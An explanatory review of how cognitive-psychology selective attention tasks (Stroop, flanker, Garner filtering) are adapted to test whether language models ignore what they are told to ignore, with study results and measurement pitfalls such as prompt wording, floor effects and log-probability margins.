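# Testing whether language models can ignore what they are told to ignore, with selective attention tasks from cognitive psychology

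## Selective attention tests and what a model is asked to ignore

Selective attention is the ability to respond to one part or property of a thing while disregarding the rest. Psychologists have measured it for almost a century by asking people to judge one property of a stimulus, such as the colour of a printed word, and ignore another, such as the word's meaning. If the property they were told to ignore still affects their speed or accuracy, selection was incomplete. Researchers now give such tasks to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

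Suppose a shop wants a model to label each product review positive or negative, and tells it to ignore how formal the writing is. The *relevant dimension* is the property the model has to judge, which here is whether the reviewer liked the product. The *irrelevant dimension* is the property the model is told to ignore, or that should not affect the answer anyway, which here is formality. A model shows *instructed focus* when it answers from the relevant dimension alone because of the instruction. *Leakage* is any change that the irrelevant dimension causes in the model's answer, or in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. If a model labels "this kettle is rubbish lol" negative and "the kettle proved unsatisfactory" positive, formality has probably leaked into the label.

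A model can show no leakage without following the instruction to ignore formality, because it may be unable to tell formal from informal writing. To attribute the result to the instruction, a tester has to run the same reviews without it, or have the model judge formality while ignoring the reviewer's verdict on the product.

The instruction also has to make clear which dimension the model should report. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models saw colour words printed in coloured ink and were asked, "What color is the word in this image?" The wording was deliberately loose and could mean either the ink colour or the colour the word names, so a model that gives the named colour has arguably not made a mistake. When the experimenters tried two phrasings on one model, the word interfered under both, but the amount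 of interference depended on how specific the prompt was.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Comparing a model's accuracy on formal and informal reviews can miss a large amount of leakage, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model classifies 100 reviews, half positive and half negative, each written once formally and once informally, and gets 90 right in each style. If its ten errors on the formal versions are all negative reviews that it called positive, and its ten errors on the informal versions are all positive reviews that it called negative, then it labels 60 of the formal reviews positive but only 40 of the informal ones. The style of writing changes the verdict on 20 of the 100 reviews, even though accuracy is the same for both styles.

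*Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that two sets of answers can each be 50% correct and still differ on every item. It therefore compares answers pair by pair with McNemar's test, which checks whether more items changed outcome in one direction than in the other. Even this test would find nothing in the review example, since ten reviews are judged correctly only when formal and ten only when informal, but a plain count of changed verdicts would catch them. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that overall scores also hid answers that flipped when models answered questions with and without irrelevant material added.

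With reviews taken straight from a website, leakage can instead raise a model's score. If dissatisfied customers tend to write formally, as people do in letters of complaint, a model that treats formality as a sign of displeasure will score higher. Accuracy on such a collection therefore cannot distinguish a model that relies only on the verdict from one that relies partly on the style.

A controlled comparison can show whether a property the model was told to ignore affects its verdict, because it changes only that property and holds the content of each review fixed. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) takes a similar approach to models that grade other models' answers. It defines scoring bias as systematically different scores for two inputs that differ only in surface attributes irrelevant to their meaning, such as an added citation or a few extra transitional phrases. Leakage is slightly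 broader, since it also covers changes that follow no consistent direction, which makes it easier to confuse with random variation. Many models pick their words partly at random, so the same review submitted twice can get two different verdicts. The tester needs to know how often that happens before attributing a changed verdict to formality.

Changing *only* the formality of a text is also hard. *Casual as an Anchor* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) treats formality as a graded scale and gives one remark at three levels. The informal version begins "LOL that was sooo weird"; the formal one begins "It appears that an unexpected event occurred". This removes the slang, but it also replaces "weird" with the milder "unexpected" and makes the speaker sound less certain that the event happened. In the paper's dataset, the formal sentences average about 80 characters and the informal ones about 49.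 If a model's verdict shifts between two such versions, it may be responding to length, to hedging or to a real softening of the opinion, and a shift caused by the softened opinion is not leakage.

### Three designs

Psychologists have three main ways of setting up what a person must ignore. The oldest is the conflict test. In the standard example, the Stroop task of 1935, a person names the ink colour of a colour word. The word matches the ink colour on *congruent* trials (RED in red ink) and names a different colour on *incongruent* trials (RED in green ink). The *congruity effect* is performance on congruent trials minus performance on incongruent trials, and it would be zero for anyone who attended only to the ink.

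In the flanker task, which Eriksen and Eriksen introduced in 1974, a person identifies the letter in the middle of a row while the letters on either side match it or differ from it. Researchers again compare congruent and incongruent trials, but the material to ignore is now in a different place from the target.

In Garner filtering, named after the psychologist Wendell Garner, a person sorts stimuli by one dimension in two kinds of series. The irrelevant dimension stays at one value in a *baseline block* and varies at random, independently of the right answer, in a *filtering block*. *Garner interference* is any loss of speed or accuracy in the filtering block compared with the baseline block. The test does not require the irrelevant dimension to suggest a competing answer.

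Stroop and flanker tasks have a longer history of use with models. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Psychophysics*, used both tasks to test 108 models that read images as well as text. *CogBattery* (2026) tested language models on text versions and included human reference scores for comparison. In both studies, models were less accurate on incongruent Stroop trials.

A conflict test cannot replace a Garner test because some stimuli contain no conflict to measure. When the word RED is printed in green ink, "red" and "green" compete as names for the ink color, and only one can be correct. Algom and Chajut (2019), in *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception*, take this logical relation to be the defining feature of a Stroop stimulus. A plain green circle lacks it, since "green" and "circle" are both true. The circle is neither more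 nor less congruent than a blue rectangle, so there are no congruent and incongruent trials to compare, and a congruity effect cannot be calculated.

Changing shapes might still slow someone naming colours, but this would show only by comparing blocks where the shape varies with blocks where it stays the same. The slowdown should be small for people, because shape and colour are a standard example of *separable* dimensions, which people can judge without interference from each other (Fitousi, 2021, *Stereotypical Processing of Emotional Faces*). Hue and saturation (how vivid a colour is) are the standard *integral* pair, which people cannot easily judge separately, even though they do not contradict each other any more than shape and colour do. Algom and Chajut make a related point about words such as CANCER, which can slow people's naming of the ink colour although they do not name a colour.

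Conflict and random variation can also occur in the same display. Berron, Frühholz and Herrmann (2015), in *Neural Control of Enhanced Filtering Demands*, asked people whether a central bar was red or blue while other coloured bars surrounded it. Every block mixed congruent and incongruent trials. The surrounding colours stayed the same throughout baseline blocks and changed at random from trial to trial in filtering blocks. A pilot group of 16 people showed both flanker interference, from conflict within a trial, and Garner interference, from variation across trials. The 24 people in the main experiment showed flanker interference but, over the session as a whole, no Garner interference. People can therefore be slowed by conflict without being measurably slowed by variation, so a score on one test is a poor substitute for a score on the other.

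The review task resembles the green circle. "Formal" is not a rival answer to "positive", so the shop's question about formality calls for a comparison like Garner's. A conflict test would need added text that names an answer, such as a headline reading "Terrible" above a glowing review. But a headline is a separate piece of text, as a flanker is a separate letter, and a model could in principle ignore all of it. It can't ignore formality in the same way, because the words that carry the opinion also carry the style. In this respect the review is closer to the Stroop stimulus, where word and colour occupy one place. *The primed Stroop is not a Stroop task* attributes the persistence of Stroop interference to word and colour forming a single object, so that attending to the colour also draws attention to the word. Whether anything similar holds for text in a model is an open question, but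 the possibility is a reason not to treat added distracting sentences and unwanted stylistic influence as the same problem.

### How a language model takes a test

A language model receives a text called the *prompt*, which is divided into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In the review task, the prompt contains the instruction and the review, and the answer may be a single word.

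A tester can therefore record both the word that the model produced and the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" at that point. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.95 for the informal version of a review and 0.70 for the formal one. The most likely answer is the same, but the difference in probability shows leakage. Linguists use a similar technique to test models on grammar. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), asking models outright whether sentences are grammatical has given mixed results, so most experiments take two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature and compare the probabilities of the key word. Models that did poorly when asked outright scored at or near ceiling on most of the phenomena tested when probabilities were compared on the same sentences.

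The tester must also decide whether earlier trials should be able to affect later ones. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes requests as stateless by default, so a conversation continues only if the developer resends its whole history with each new message. A tester can therefore submit 200 reviews as 200 independent calls, in which no review affects the next, or as one continuing conversation, in which each review follows all the earlier ones and their answers. The tester can also write the earlier answers by hand, which gives more control over a subject's past than a psychologist has.

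People carry memories from one trial to the next, so human testing has no equivalent of the independent call. This matters little for a conflict test, because the conflict is within each trial, but it matters a good deal for a Garner test. Berron and colleagues suggest that Garner interference may involve short-term memory, since it usually arises across blocks and not within a single display. If a tester sends every review as an independent call, the other reviews in the block cannot affect the model's answer.

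Many current models also generate reasoning before they answer. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude Opus 5.5 uses 32 output tokens on a multiple-choice question whose visible answer is one letter, although the request did not ask for thinking. A model that reasons first can restate its instruction, list the reviewer's complaints and then answer from the list. Its final answer may show no leakage even if its initial judgment did, so studies need to report results with and without reasoning separately.

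### Two things called attention

Most language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network whose central operation also bears the name "attention". As Millière (2025), in *Transformers*, explains it, the network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of the others, which yields a score for each, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The result for the current token is a weighted sum,

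output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ,

where v₁ to vₙ are the values of the tokens and α₁ to αₙ their weights. The network does this many times over, in parallel and in successive layers. Millière calls the label "potentially misleading", and notes that insights from cognitive science did not directly inspire the design.

Psychologists mean something else by attention, though they have never agreed on a definition. The entry on attention in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science offers a working condition, that a person who mentally selects a target in order to perform a task is attending to that target. In the laboratory, the experimenter's instructions set the target. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) describes the core of attention as the flexible control of limited resources. Lindsay argues that the transformer's attention operation has more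 to do with building a good encoding of each word in its context than with selecting information for a task when resources are limited. The closest psychological process, Lindsay suggests, may be priming, as when people recognise "doctor" faster after reading "hospital". Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024) also find that human and transformer attention differ notably in their capacity limits, their pathways and the role of intention.

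*From generative AI to the brain* suggests that bottom-up attention, the kind that a loud bang or a bright colour captures, could count as a restricted variant of the transformer's attention operation. Even if it does, selective attention tests require a different kind of attention, since a person who names the ink colour and ignores the word is following an instruction against the pull of the stimulus.

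An instruction such as "ignore the formality" enters the weighting only as more tokens in the prompt. In most chat models each token draws only on the tokens before it, so an instruction placed before the review can affect how the model encodes the review's words. An instruction placed after the review can affect only what the model does with those encodings. A large weight on a word does not prove leakage. Lindsay cautions that attention weights do not always explain a network's output as one would expect, and the formality of a review is spread over many words that the model needs for its verdict. Evidence for leakage has to come from comparing the model's answers and their probabilities across inputs that differ in the ignored property.

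## Conflict tests: the Stroop and flanker tasks given to models

Conflict tests make that comparison in its simplest form, by setting accuracy on congruent trials against accuracy on incongruent ones.

### The Stroop task in people

A session of the Stroop task takes a few minutes. *An Exploratory Study of the Short‐Term Association of Resistance Training* describes a version in which the words RED, BLUE and GREEN appear one at a time in red, blue or green letters. The person is told to ignore the word and report the ink colour by pressing the left button for red, the middle one for blue or the right one for green. Each stimulus stays on the screen for one second, and the next follows a second and a half later. After 12 practice trials, the person completes 90 scored trials, split equally among congruent, incongruent and neutral. Neutral trials show XXXX in coloured ink, so there is no colour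 word to read.

The neutral trials split the congruity effect into a cost and a benefit. *Interference* is the time that a conflicting word adds, and *facilitation* is the time that a matching word saves:

interference = time on incongruent trials − time on neutral trials

facilitation = time on neutral trials − time on congruent trials

Suppose someone averages 620 milliseconds on congruent trials, 650 on neutral ones and 730 on incongruent ones. Interference is 80 milliseconds and facilitation is 30, for a total congruity effect of 110. Accuracy can be split the same way, but the subtractions are reversed because higher accuracy is better.

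The measured interference depends on the neutral stimulus. *Dissociating task, semantic, and response conflict in cognitive aging* used both rows of shapes and words unrelated to colour, such as AREA. People have to avoid reading AREA too, so a comparison with AREA leaves out the interference that any word causes, while a comparison with shapes includes it. The experiment also varied the level of conflict. GRASS in blue ink only brings a different colour to mind. PINK in yellow ink names a different colour, but pink was never a possible answer in the experiment. RED in blue ink names a different colour that was a possible answer on other trials.

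### The flanker task in people

*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes the letter version of the flanker task, in which a person looks at the centre of a row of letters and presses one key if the central letter is X or C and another if it is B or V. Because two letters share each key, the flankers can look different from the target but be assigned to the same key, as in the congruent row XXCXX. In BBCBB, the flankers are assigned to the other key. Both rows mix letters, so comparing them measures competition between the two responses rather than only the difficulty of a mixed row. A neutral row would surround the C with letters that have no key, such as TTCTT, and the formulas for interference and facilitation would stay the same.

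People typically respond in 300 to 500 milliseconds and get 93% to 96% of the incongruent rows right, so conflict affects their response times more than their accuracy.

Many laboratories use arrows instead of letters, as in the row → → ← → → (an example from *Moving From Bilingual Traits to States*). The person reports which way the middle arrow points and doesn't have to learn which key goes with which letter, because the arrow shows the answer.

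### What changes when a model takes the test

Plain text has no ink colour, so *CogBattery* gives each word a written colour label. An item might pair the word RED with the label "green", and the model has to name the label. People have had far more practice at reading words than at naming colours, which gives the word an advantage in the original task. In the text version, the colour is also a word, and the model processes both in the same way. Because the word and the label are separate pieces of text, the item resembles a flanker display more than a Stroop stimulus. A model could fail it simply by mixing up which of the two it should report.

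An image of the Stroop task preserves the ink colour of the words, but only models that accept images can take the test. The tester must also check that the model can recognise the colours and read the words when the two don't conflict.

The letter flanker task needs less adapting because a row of letters is already text. But if a model's tokenizer cuts XXCXX into XX, CX and X, the target has no token of its own. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, checked that no two letters in their rows shared a token. A language model also has to work out the middle of the row from the order of the tokens, whereas a person can look straight at the middle of a short row.

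Neither version has a deadline or buttons to press. Some human errors come from hurrying or from a slip of the finger. Removing the deadline probably helps a model less than it would help a person, because a model that answers immediately does about the same amount of computation before its first word whether or not it is timed. The nearest equivalent of extra time is written reasoning before the answer. Most of the studies below compare accuracy because there are no reaction times to record, though some also look at the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

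### Colour labels in place of ink

*CogBattery* tested 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models worked through trial sequences that three participants in an earlier human study had seen, and the human scores came from 521 people in that study.

On congruent trials, the models averaged 92.6% and the people 97.6%. On incongruent trials, the people fell to 92.5% and the models to 55.5%. The congruity effect was about 37 percentage points for the models and 5 for the people.

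On incongruent trials, the models gave the word they had been told to disregard, instead of the colour label, 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. These responses made up more than four fifths of the models' errors, so these models were mostly not guessing or garbling their replies.

The reason they did so is less clear. Fifty-one of the 54 models passed a minimum check by scoring above chance on congruent trials, but a model can pass by reading the word, because the word and label agree. A model that misunderstood the task and always reported the word would score 100% on congruent trials and 0% on incongruent ones. Neutral trials, which use a word that is not a colour, would have exposed such a model, but the Stroop part of the battery has none. No person took the text version either, so the 32-point gap between models and people reflects a difference in tasks as well as a difference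 between the two groups.

The congruity effect seems to be closer to the human one in larger models. Among the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more, it exceeded the human effect by only 4.3 points on average, with a 95% interval from 3.1 points below the human effect to 14.2 above it, and only three of the nine showed a larger effect than people. The evidence for a trend is weak, because the experimenters found no reliable relation between size and the congruity effect when they fitted a statistical model to the whole panel. Still, the average of 37 points describes the smaller models much better than the larger ones.

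### Letter rows, arrow rows and the missing centre

De Langis and colleagues gave the letter flanker task to six open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 32 rows of five to eleven letters and combined each with 30 variants of the prompt, for 960 trials per model. The model had to answer A for a central X or C and L for a central V or B. Accuracy was nearly perfect on congruent rows and about 40% to 60% on incongruent ones. Even when a model got an incongruent row right, it tended to give the right answer a lower probability than on congruent rows.

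Guessing between two possible answers would give 50% accuracy. The models cannot have been guessing throughout, or they would have done just as badly on congruent rows. A bias towards one key would not explain the gap either, as long as X and C were in the centre equally often in both kinds of row, because the bias would then affect accuracy equally in both. The prompt could have encouraged such a bias, since both of its worked examples had C in the centre and A as the answer.

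A harder problem is that a model may fail to locate the centre letter. If it reads the letter next to the centre instead, it will still answer correctly on congruent rows but wrongly on incongruent ones. Its scores will then match those of a model that finds the target but is swayed by the flankers. De Langis and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it to later work. Neutral rows would help distinguish the two cases, because a model that reads the wrong letter in TTCTT gets a T, which has no assigned answer.

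Their later study adds a relevant comparison. De Langis and colleagues ran the task on models with and without written reasoning:

| Model | Congruent | Incongruent | Congruity effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.4% | 47.1% | 47.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning variant | 97.7% | 91.0% | 6.7 points |
| Qwen 32B, no reasoning | 91.7% | 63.8% | 27.9 points |
| Qwen 32B, with reasoning | 99.4% | 98.5% | 0.9 points |

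Reasoning removed most of the effect in one model and nearly all of it in the other. The models needed hundreds of tokens, sometimes thousands, for a task that takes a person under half a second, and they wrote just as much about congruent rows, where any letter gives the right answer. One model's reasoning raised the possibility that "the middle letter isn't the exact center, but the third in the sequence", which suggests that finding the centre was at least part of the difficulty.

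The two studies differ on whether to include reasoning in the comparison. The 2025 paper excludes it on the grounds that the human task is designed to prevent deliberation. That is the right choice for testing how well a model selects the target in a single step. The second and fourth rows of the table are more relevant to someone who plans to use the model with reasoning on.

Conflict seems to affect models much less when the task uses arrows instead of letters. In the arrow version from *CogBattery*, where the model answers LEFT or RIGHT, conflict lowered the 54 models' scores by 12.5 points on average and people's by 5.9. The models' average is uncertain enough that the difference might be zero. One explanation for the milder result is that the letter task requires the model to find the centre and also remember which letters go with A and which with L, whereas an arrow only needs translating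 into a word.

But the small average is mostly a floor effect. Only 18 of the 54 models scored above chance on congruent rows, where every arrow points the same way and there is nothing to ignore. In those 18, conflict lowered accuracy by about 38 points. The average over all 54 is 12.5 points, so the mean effect in the other 36 must be almost exactly zero. Those models were already at chance without conflict, so they had no accuracy to lose. Perhaps they could not connect the arrow symbols with the words LEFT and RIGHT, or the cues that accompanied the arrows confused them. Either way, their near-zero effect is not evidence of good attention.

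Among models that could do the task, conflicting arrows hurt performance about as much as conflicting letters did in the two models without reasoning in the table. The response rule may still add to the effect, but these results can be explained without it. In image tests, Luo and colleagues asked models simply to identify the central letter or number, with no response rule, and still found a strong congruity effect. Performance followed nearly the same pattern when they replaced the characters with arrows and other symbols. To measure what the rule adds, a tester would have to give the same models the same letters twice, once with the A and L rule and once with an instruction to name the middle letter.

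### One coloured word in an image

Luo and colleagues also ran the Stroop task with images of coloured words. They used 84 images in seven colours, half congruent and half incongruent, and offered two answers for each. Models with roughly 3 billion to 30 billion parameters were close to perfect on congruent trials but below chance on incongruent ones. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so these models were systematically following the word instead of the ink colour. The largest models, at around 100 billion parameters, were at ceiling on both kinds of trial. Results on the flanker tasks were similar.

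To check whether the models could read the images, the experimenters tested colour naming, word reading and character recognition without conflict. They describe the results as at or near ceiling, but overall accuracy was 85%, so some models may have misread the images.

The models then took a harder version, "Stroop Squared", which psychologists designed because the ordinary task does not distinguish well between people. The model has to choose the option whose *meaning* matches the *ink* of the target word, and the answer options add further conflicts. No model scored near ceiling on both the fully congruent and the fully incongruent trials. Large models that had solved the standard task, including GPT-4o, now showed the strong congruity effect that medium-sized models had shown before. A model can therefore score perfectly on the standard task because it is too easy, even though conflict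 still affects the model.

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models*, from October 2026, used ten colour words in ten inks, which gives 10 congruent and 90 incongruent images. One mistake on a congruent image therefore changes the congruent score by ten points. Six older open models answered a loosely worded question about the colour of the word. Most were perfect on the congruent images. On the incongruent images, Kosmos-2 never reported the ink, InstructBLIP reported it 28.9% of the time, and LLaVA reported it 54.4% of the time. LLaVA was the only model that reported the ink more often than the word. BLIP-2 often named both, as in "The word BLUE is written in red", which is a true description and hardly a failure of attention.

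The study's most useful result is that accuracy varied with the wording of the instruction. Qwen2-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, named the ink colour in 60.0% of incongruent images when a short prompt asked for the ink colour of the text, but in 31.1% when a longer prompt included the instruction "Ignore the written word". The study suggests that mentioning the word may draw the model towards it. That is possible, but the prompts also differ in other ways, and another version that asked for the ink colour, "not the written word", scored 45%.

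With the same model and images, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97% across nine prompt wordings. The best prompt asked "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" The worst began with "Ink color only". The study credits the good results to clear and specific prompts, but "Ink color only" is also very specific. No simple rule seems to predict which wording will work.

Instructed focus is hard to measure in models because the results depend on how the prompt is worded. In the human task, "ignore the word" is the standard instruction, and experimenters assume that people understand it. With a model, one wording can make the congruity effect nearly disappear and another can make it look overwhelming, so a score from a single prompt reflects the prompt as much as the model. De Langis and colleagues found that wording can even change which model looks better. Across their five tasks, when one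 prompt put Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B at least ten points apart, a different prompt had a 0.16 probability of reversing their order by at least as much.

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, to find the source of the pull towards the word. CLIP chose the caption with the right ink colour for only 20% of incongruent images. This rose to about 78% with scrambled letters such as GREL, and to 100% when the letters were unreadable because they had the same colour as the background. CLIP could therefore detect the ink colour, but a readable word interfered with its choice of caption.

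A further control suggests that a word's meaning matters less than whether it is one of the available answers. The experimenters printed the nonsense word "zarp" in every ink colour and added "zarp" to CLIP's list of possible answers. CLIP chose it every time. In human terms, this is an extreme version of the difference between PINK and RED in the graded experiment. The result looks more like matching text to text than a conflict between two colours.

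Inside CLIP, the numerical patterns that represent words are about twice as strong as those that represent inks, and more distinct from one another. When the experimenters edited an image's internal representation, swapping one word for another always worked, but swapping one ink for another worked only 37% of the time. Many models that converse about images process them with an encoder of this kind, which may be one reason they favour the word. It cannot be the whole reason, because LLaVA, which reported the ink most often on the loosely worded question, is built on a larger version of CLIP.

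### Forty coloured words in an image

All of these tests show one word or one row at a time. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, put a whole list of coloured words into one image and asked for all the ink colours. PNAS Nexus published the study in June 2026, and its press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, reports that GPT-4o named 91% of the inks correctly in incongruent lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held steady up to twenty words and fell to 24% at forty. People slow down on such lists but stay accurate.

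In lists that mixed congruent and incongruent words, accuracy on the incongruent ones dropped to nearly zero. One possible reason is that each answer becomes part of the text the model continues. After a run of congruent words, the answers so far fit "read the word" just as well as "name the ink", and the model has had more practice at reading. If this is right, the extra loss of accuracy should disappear when each word is presented in its own image and in a separate call.

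Recognising the test did not prevent a model from making errors on it. Given a list of ten incongruent words and no instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the Stroop task and listed the words with their ink colours, but got only seven of the ten right.

Losing their place in the list of forty items probably doesn't explain the models' errors. According to heise online's *Stroop effect*, the models also correctly named the colours of all the rows of Xs used as a control, each as long as the colour word it replaced. A model that skipped or repeated items should have done so with the Xs as well. The near-zero scores in mixed lists are further evidence against this explanation, since a model that had lost its place would still name the right colour now and then by luck.

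Losing track may still explain a small part of the fall. According to heise online, accuracy also dipped at forty words when every word matched its ink, where conflict can't cause errors. Models may also keep their place differently in lists of Xs and lists of words. A row of Xs has only colour to go on, but a model might move through a list of words by reading them, and then answer with the words it read instead of their ink colours. A tester could check this by numbering the words and asking for the ink colour of a single one, such as number 23.

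Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) draw the much broader conclusion that the transformer's attention mechanism lacks *executive control*, the capacity to hold back a habitual response in favour of the one the task requires. In *Supplementary Materials*, they point out that the models read the words almost perfectly and did very well on congruent lists, so they failed specifically at handling conflict. They think more training of the same kind of model will not fix this, and that a new mechanism may have to be built in.

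One objection is that tests of two models from 2024 cannot reveal a limit of the transformer architecture, because a claim about the architecture covers every transformer, including ones that nobody has trained yet. The researchers anticipated this and added GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which Digital Today reports improved only a little on their predecessors. This makes it less likely that the problem was peculiar to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it does not show that the architecture is the cause, because the newer models share more with the older ones than their basic design. Companies train them in similar ways, on data in which reading text is common and listing ink colours is rare. According to the PNAS Nexus release, the models have had better training in word reading than in colour naming.

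If the models fail because of insufficient training, a transformer trained to name ink colours in short lists should stay accurate on much longer ones. If the architecture is the cause, training should improve its accuracy on short lists, but that accuracy should still collapse as the lists get longer.

The broad version of the claim looks too strong, because some transformers did override the conflicting cue. The largest models in the tests by Luo and colleagues named the ink of single words almost without error, and the Qwen model that de Langis and colleagues tested got 98.5% of incongruent letter rows right once it could reason. A narrower claim remains, that transformers cannot keep this up over a long list within one answer. The follow-up supports this for the models of 2025, but those were all more than a year old by December 2026, and it leaves open how the models of late 2026 would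 do with forty words.

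## Scores that replace reaction time

Conflict mostly slows people down. Someone might take 430 milliseconds on congruent flanker rows and 480 milliseconds on incongruent ones, and get nearly all of both right.

When a language model answers in one word, its response time is not comparable to a person's reaction time. It depends more on the hardware than on the problem, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. Accuracy may not reveal a difference either, because a capable model may answer every trial of both kinds correctly. Testers have therefore looked for signs of conflict in the model's errors, the probabilities behind its answers, the length of its reasoning and the network layer at which the answer first appears.

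### Errors and their type

Counting errors requires only the model's answers, so it works on any model, including those with private weights. It is useful only if the conflict is strong enough to change some answers.

Differences in accuracy are also hard to compare between models. A two-point fall from 99% to 97% triples the number of errors, while the same fall from 75% to 73% hardly changes it.

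The type of error can be more informative than the number of errors. In the text version of the Stroop task, for example, the models answered with the word itself in most of their errors. The letter flanker task has only two keys, so its errors can't be separated by type.

Another task from *CogBattery* shows that models can show the same effect as people while making different errors. In the 2-back task, the model reads a series of letters and reports a match when the current letter is the same as the one two places earlier. Both people and models wrongly report more matches for lures, which are designed to resemble matches, than for ordinary non-matching letters. But the models also reported matches for 32.8% of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7.1% for people. Much of the models' apparent susceptibility to lures may therefore be a general tendency to answer "match". Signal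 detection measures can separate this tendency from the ability to tell matches from non-matches.

Researchers also have to decide how to score unusable replies. *CogBattery* counts them as wrong, which can make a formatting problem look like a failure of attention, although almost none of its replies were invalid. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) dropped them, which removed up to 30% of one model's trials. If garbled replies come from the hard trials, dropping those trials makes a model look better than it is.

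### The log-probability margin

The *log-probability margin* is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and each extra nat multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by about 2.7. Take the review whose informal version got "positive" with a probability of 0.95 and whose formal version got it with 0.70. If "positive" is right and "negative" takes the rest, the margins are

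log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 nats

log(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85 nats

Formality has lowered the right answer's margin over the wrong one by 2.1 nats. Accuracy on a two-way choice depends only on whether this margin is above or below zero, not on how far it is from zero.

The tester needs the probabilities of both answers. Models with open weights always provide them, but some commercial services return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, which may not include the wrong answer. De Langis and colleagues left closed models and reasoning models out of their 2025 flanker test because they needed probabilities at specific points in the response. Written reasoning is also a problem because once a model has written "the centre letter is C, so the answer is A", the probability of A is close to 1, even if there was conflict earlier.

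The margin also depends on which wrong answer the tester chooses, since it leaves out every other word the model might produce. When an answer spans several tokens, the tester must either add up their log-probabilities, which penalises long answers, or average them.

### Defining "doctor" as "forest"

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, used the margin to measure a conflict between a word's usual meaning and a temporary one. In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to complete a phrase asking for a word related to "doctor", using only the glossary. The target is "forest". The lure is "hospital", which fits the usual meaning of "doctor" that the model should now disregard. For each prompt x, Wang computes

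S(x) = log P(target | x) − log P(lure | x).

A low S on its own would prove little, because "hospital" might be a likelier word than "forest" in any prompt of this kind. Each item therefore has neutral versions, in which a word with a weak meaning, such as "class", replaces "doctor" in both the definition and the question. Target and lure stay the same. Interference is the average margin over the neutral versions minus the margin in the conflict version:

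interference = mean S(neutral) − S(conflict).

For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, the average over six neutral words was 16.64 nats and the conflict margin was 8.03 nats. Interference was therefore 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61 nats. Using "class" alone would have given 8.75 nats.

S stays positive in the conflict version, so the model still gives the right answer the higher probability. The odds of "forest" over "hospital" are about 3,000 to one, compared with about 17 million to one in the neutral versions. The usual meaning of "doctor" has cut the odds by a factor of more than 5,000, but a tester who forced a choice between the two words would need thousands of trials to see a single error.

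A shift of 8.61 nats changes the preferred answer only if it is larger than the neutral margin. If that margin were 5 nats, the shift would make "hospital" the preferred answer. But the amount of interference may vary between prompts. It averaged 3.15 nats when Wang phrased the definitions as rules of a game, and 1.75 nats when they appeared as conventions of a technical document.

The doctor item is also an extreme case. The full set has 176 items in four phrasings, and Wang ran it on 11 open models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately. Average interference ranged from 1.31 nats in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 2.71 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which means that the usual meaning typically cut the odds by a factor of 4 to 15. Individual items varied a good deal. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, only 61% of the observations showed any interference.

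The items use four types of redefinition. Wang also measured how strongly each model preferred the lure when the prompt contained no redefinition. This prompt asked for a word related to "doctor", and Wang subtracted the log-probability of "forest" from that of "hospital". The last column gives the extra interference associated with each additional nat of this preference.

| Type of redefinition | Example, with lure | Mean interference (nats) | Observations with interference | Extra interference per nat of preference |
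|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means "big" (tiny) | 1.16 | 70% | 0.026 |
| Arbitrary | "apple" means "river" (fruit) | 3.97 | 92% | 0.202 |
| Another sense or namesake | "jaguar" means "car" (animal) | 2.66 | 86% | 0.150 |
| Technical sense | "thread" means "process" (sewing) | 2.54 | 84% | 0.185 |

In three of the types, then, the more strongly a model prefers the familiar answer, the harder it is for the model to follow the new definition. The slopes are well below 1, though. A model that ignored the definition would lose roughly one nat of margin for every nat of ordinary preference. These models lost at most a fifth of that, so the definitions seem to have blocked most of the preference's effect.

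Opposites are the exception. Their slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and their average interference is the smallest, even though Wang considers them the closest match to the Stroop task. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the average was negative, at −0.63 nats. Wang points out that these prompts asked for a synonym, while the others asked for a related word, so the wording may be responsible. Alternatively, "small" may prime "big" almost as strongly as it primes "tiny", in which case the usual meaning would support the target as well as the lure.

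The scoring method can also reverse the sign of the interference, as it did for the opposites in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. Interference was 0.34 nats when Wang added up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens and −0.59 nats when Wang averaged them. The sign changed in only this one of the 44 combinations of model and redefinition type.

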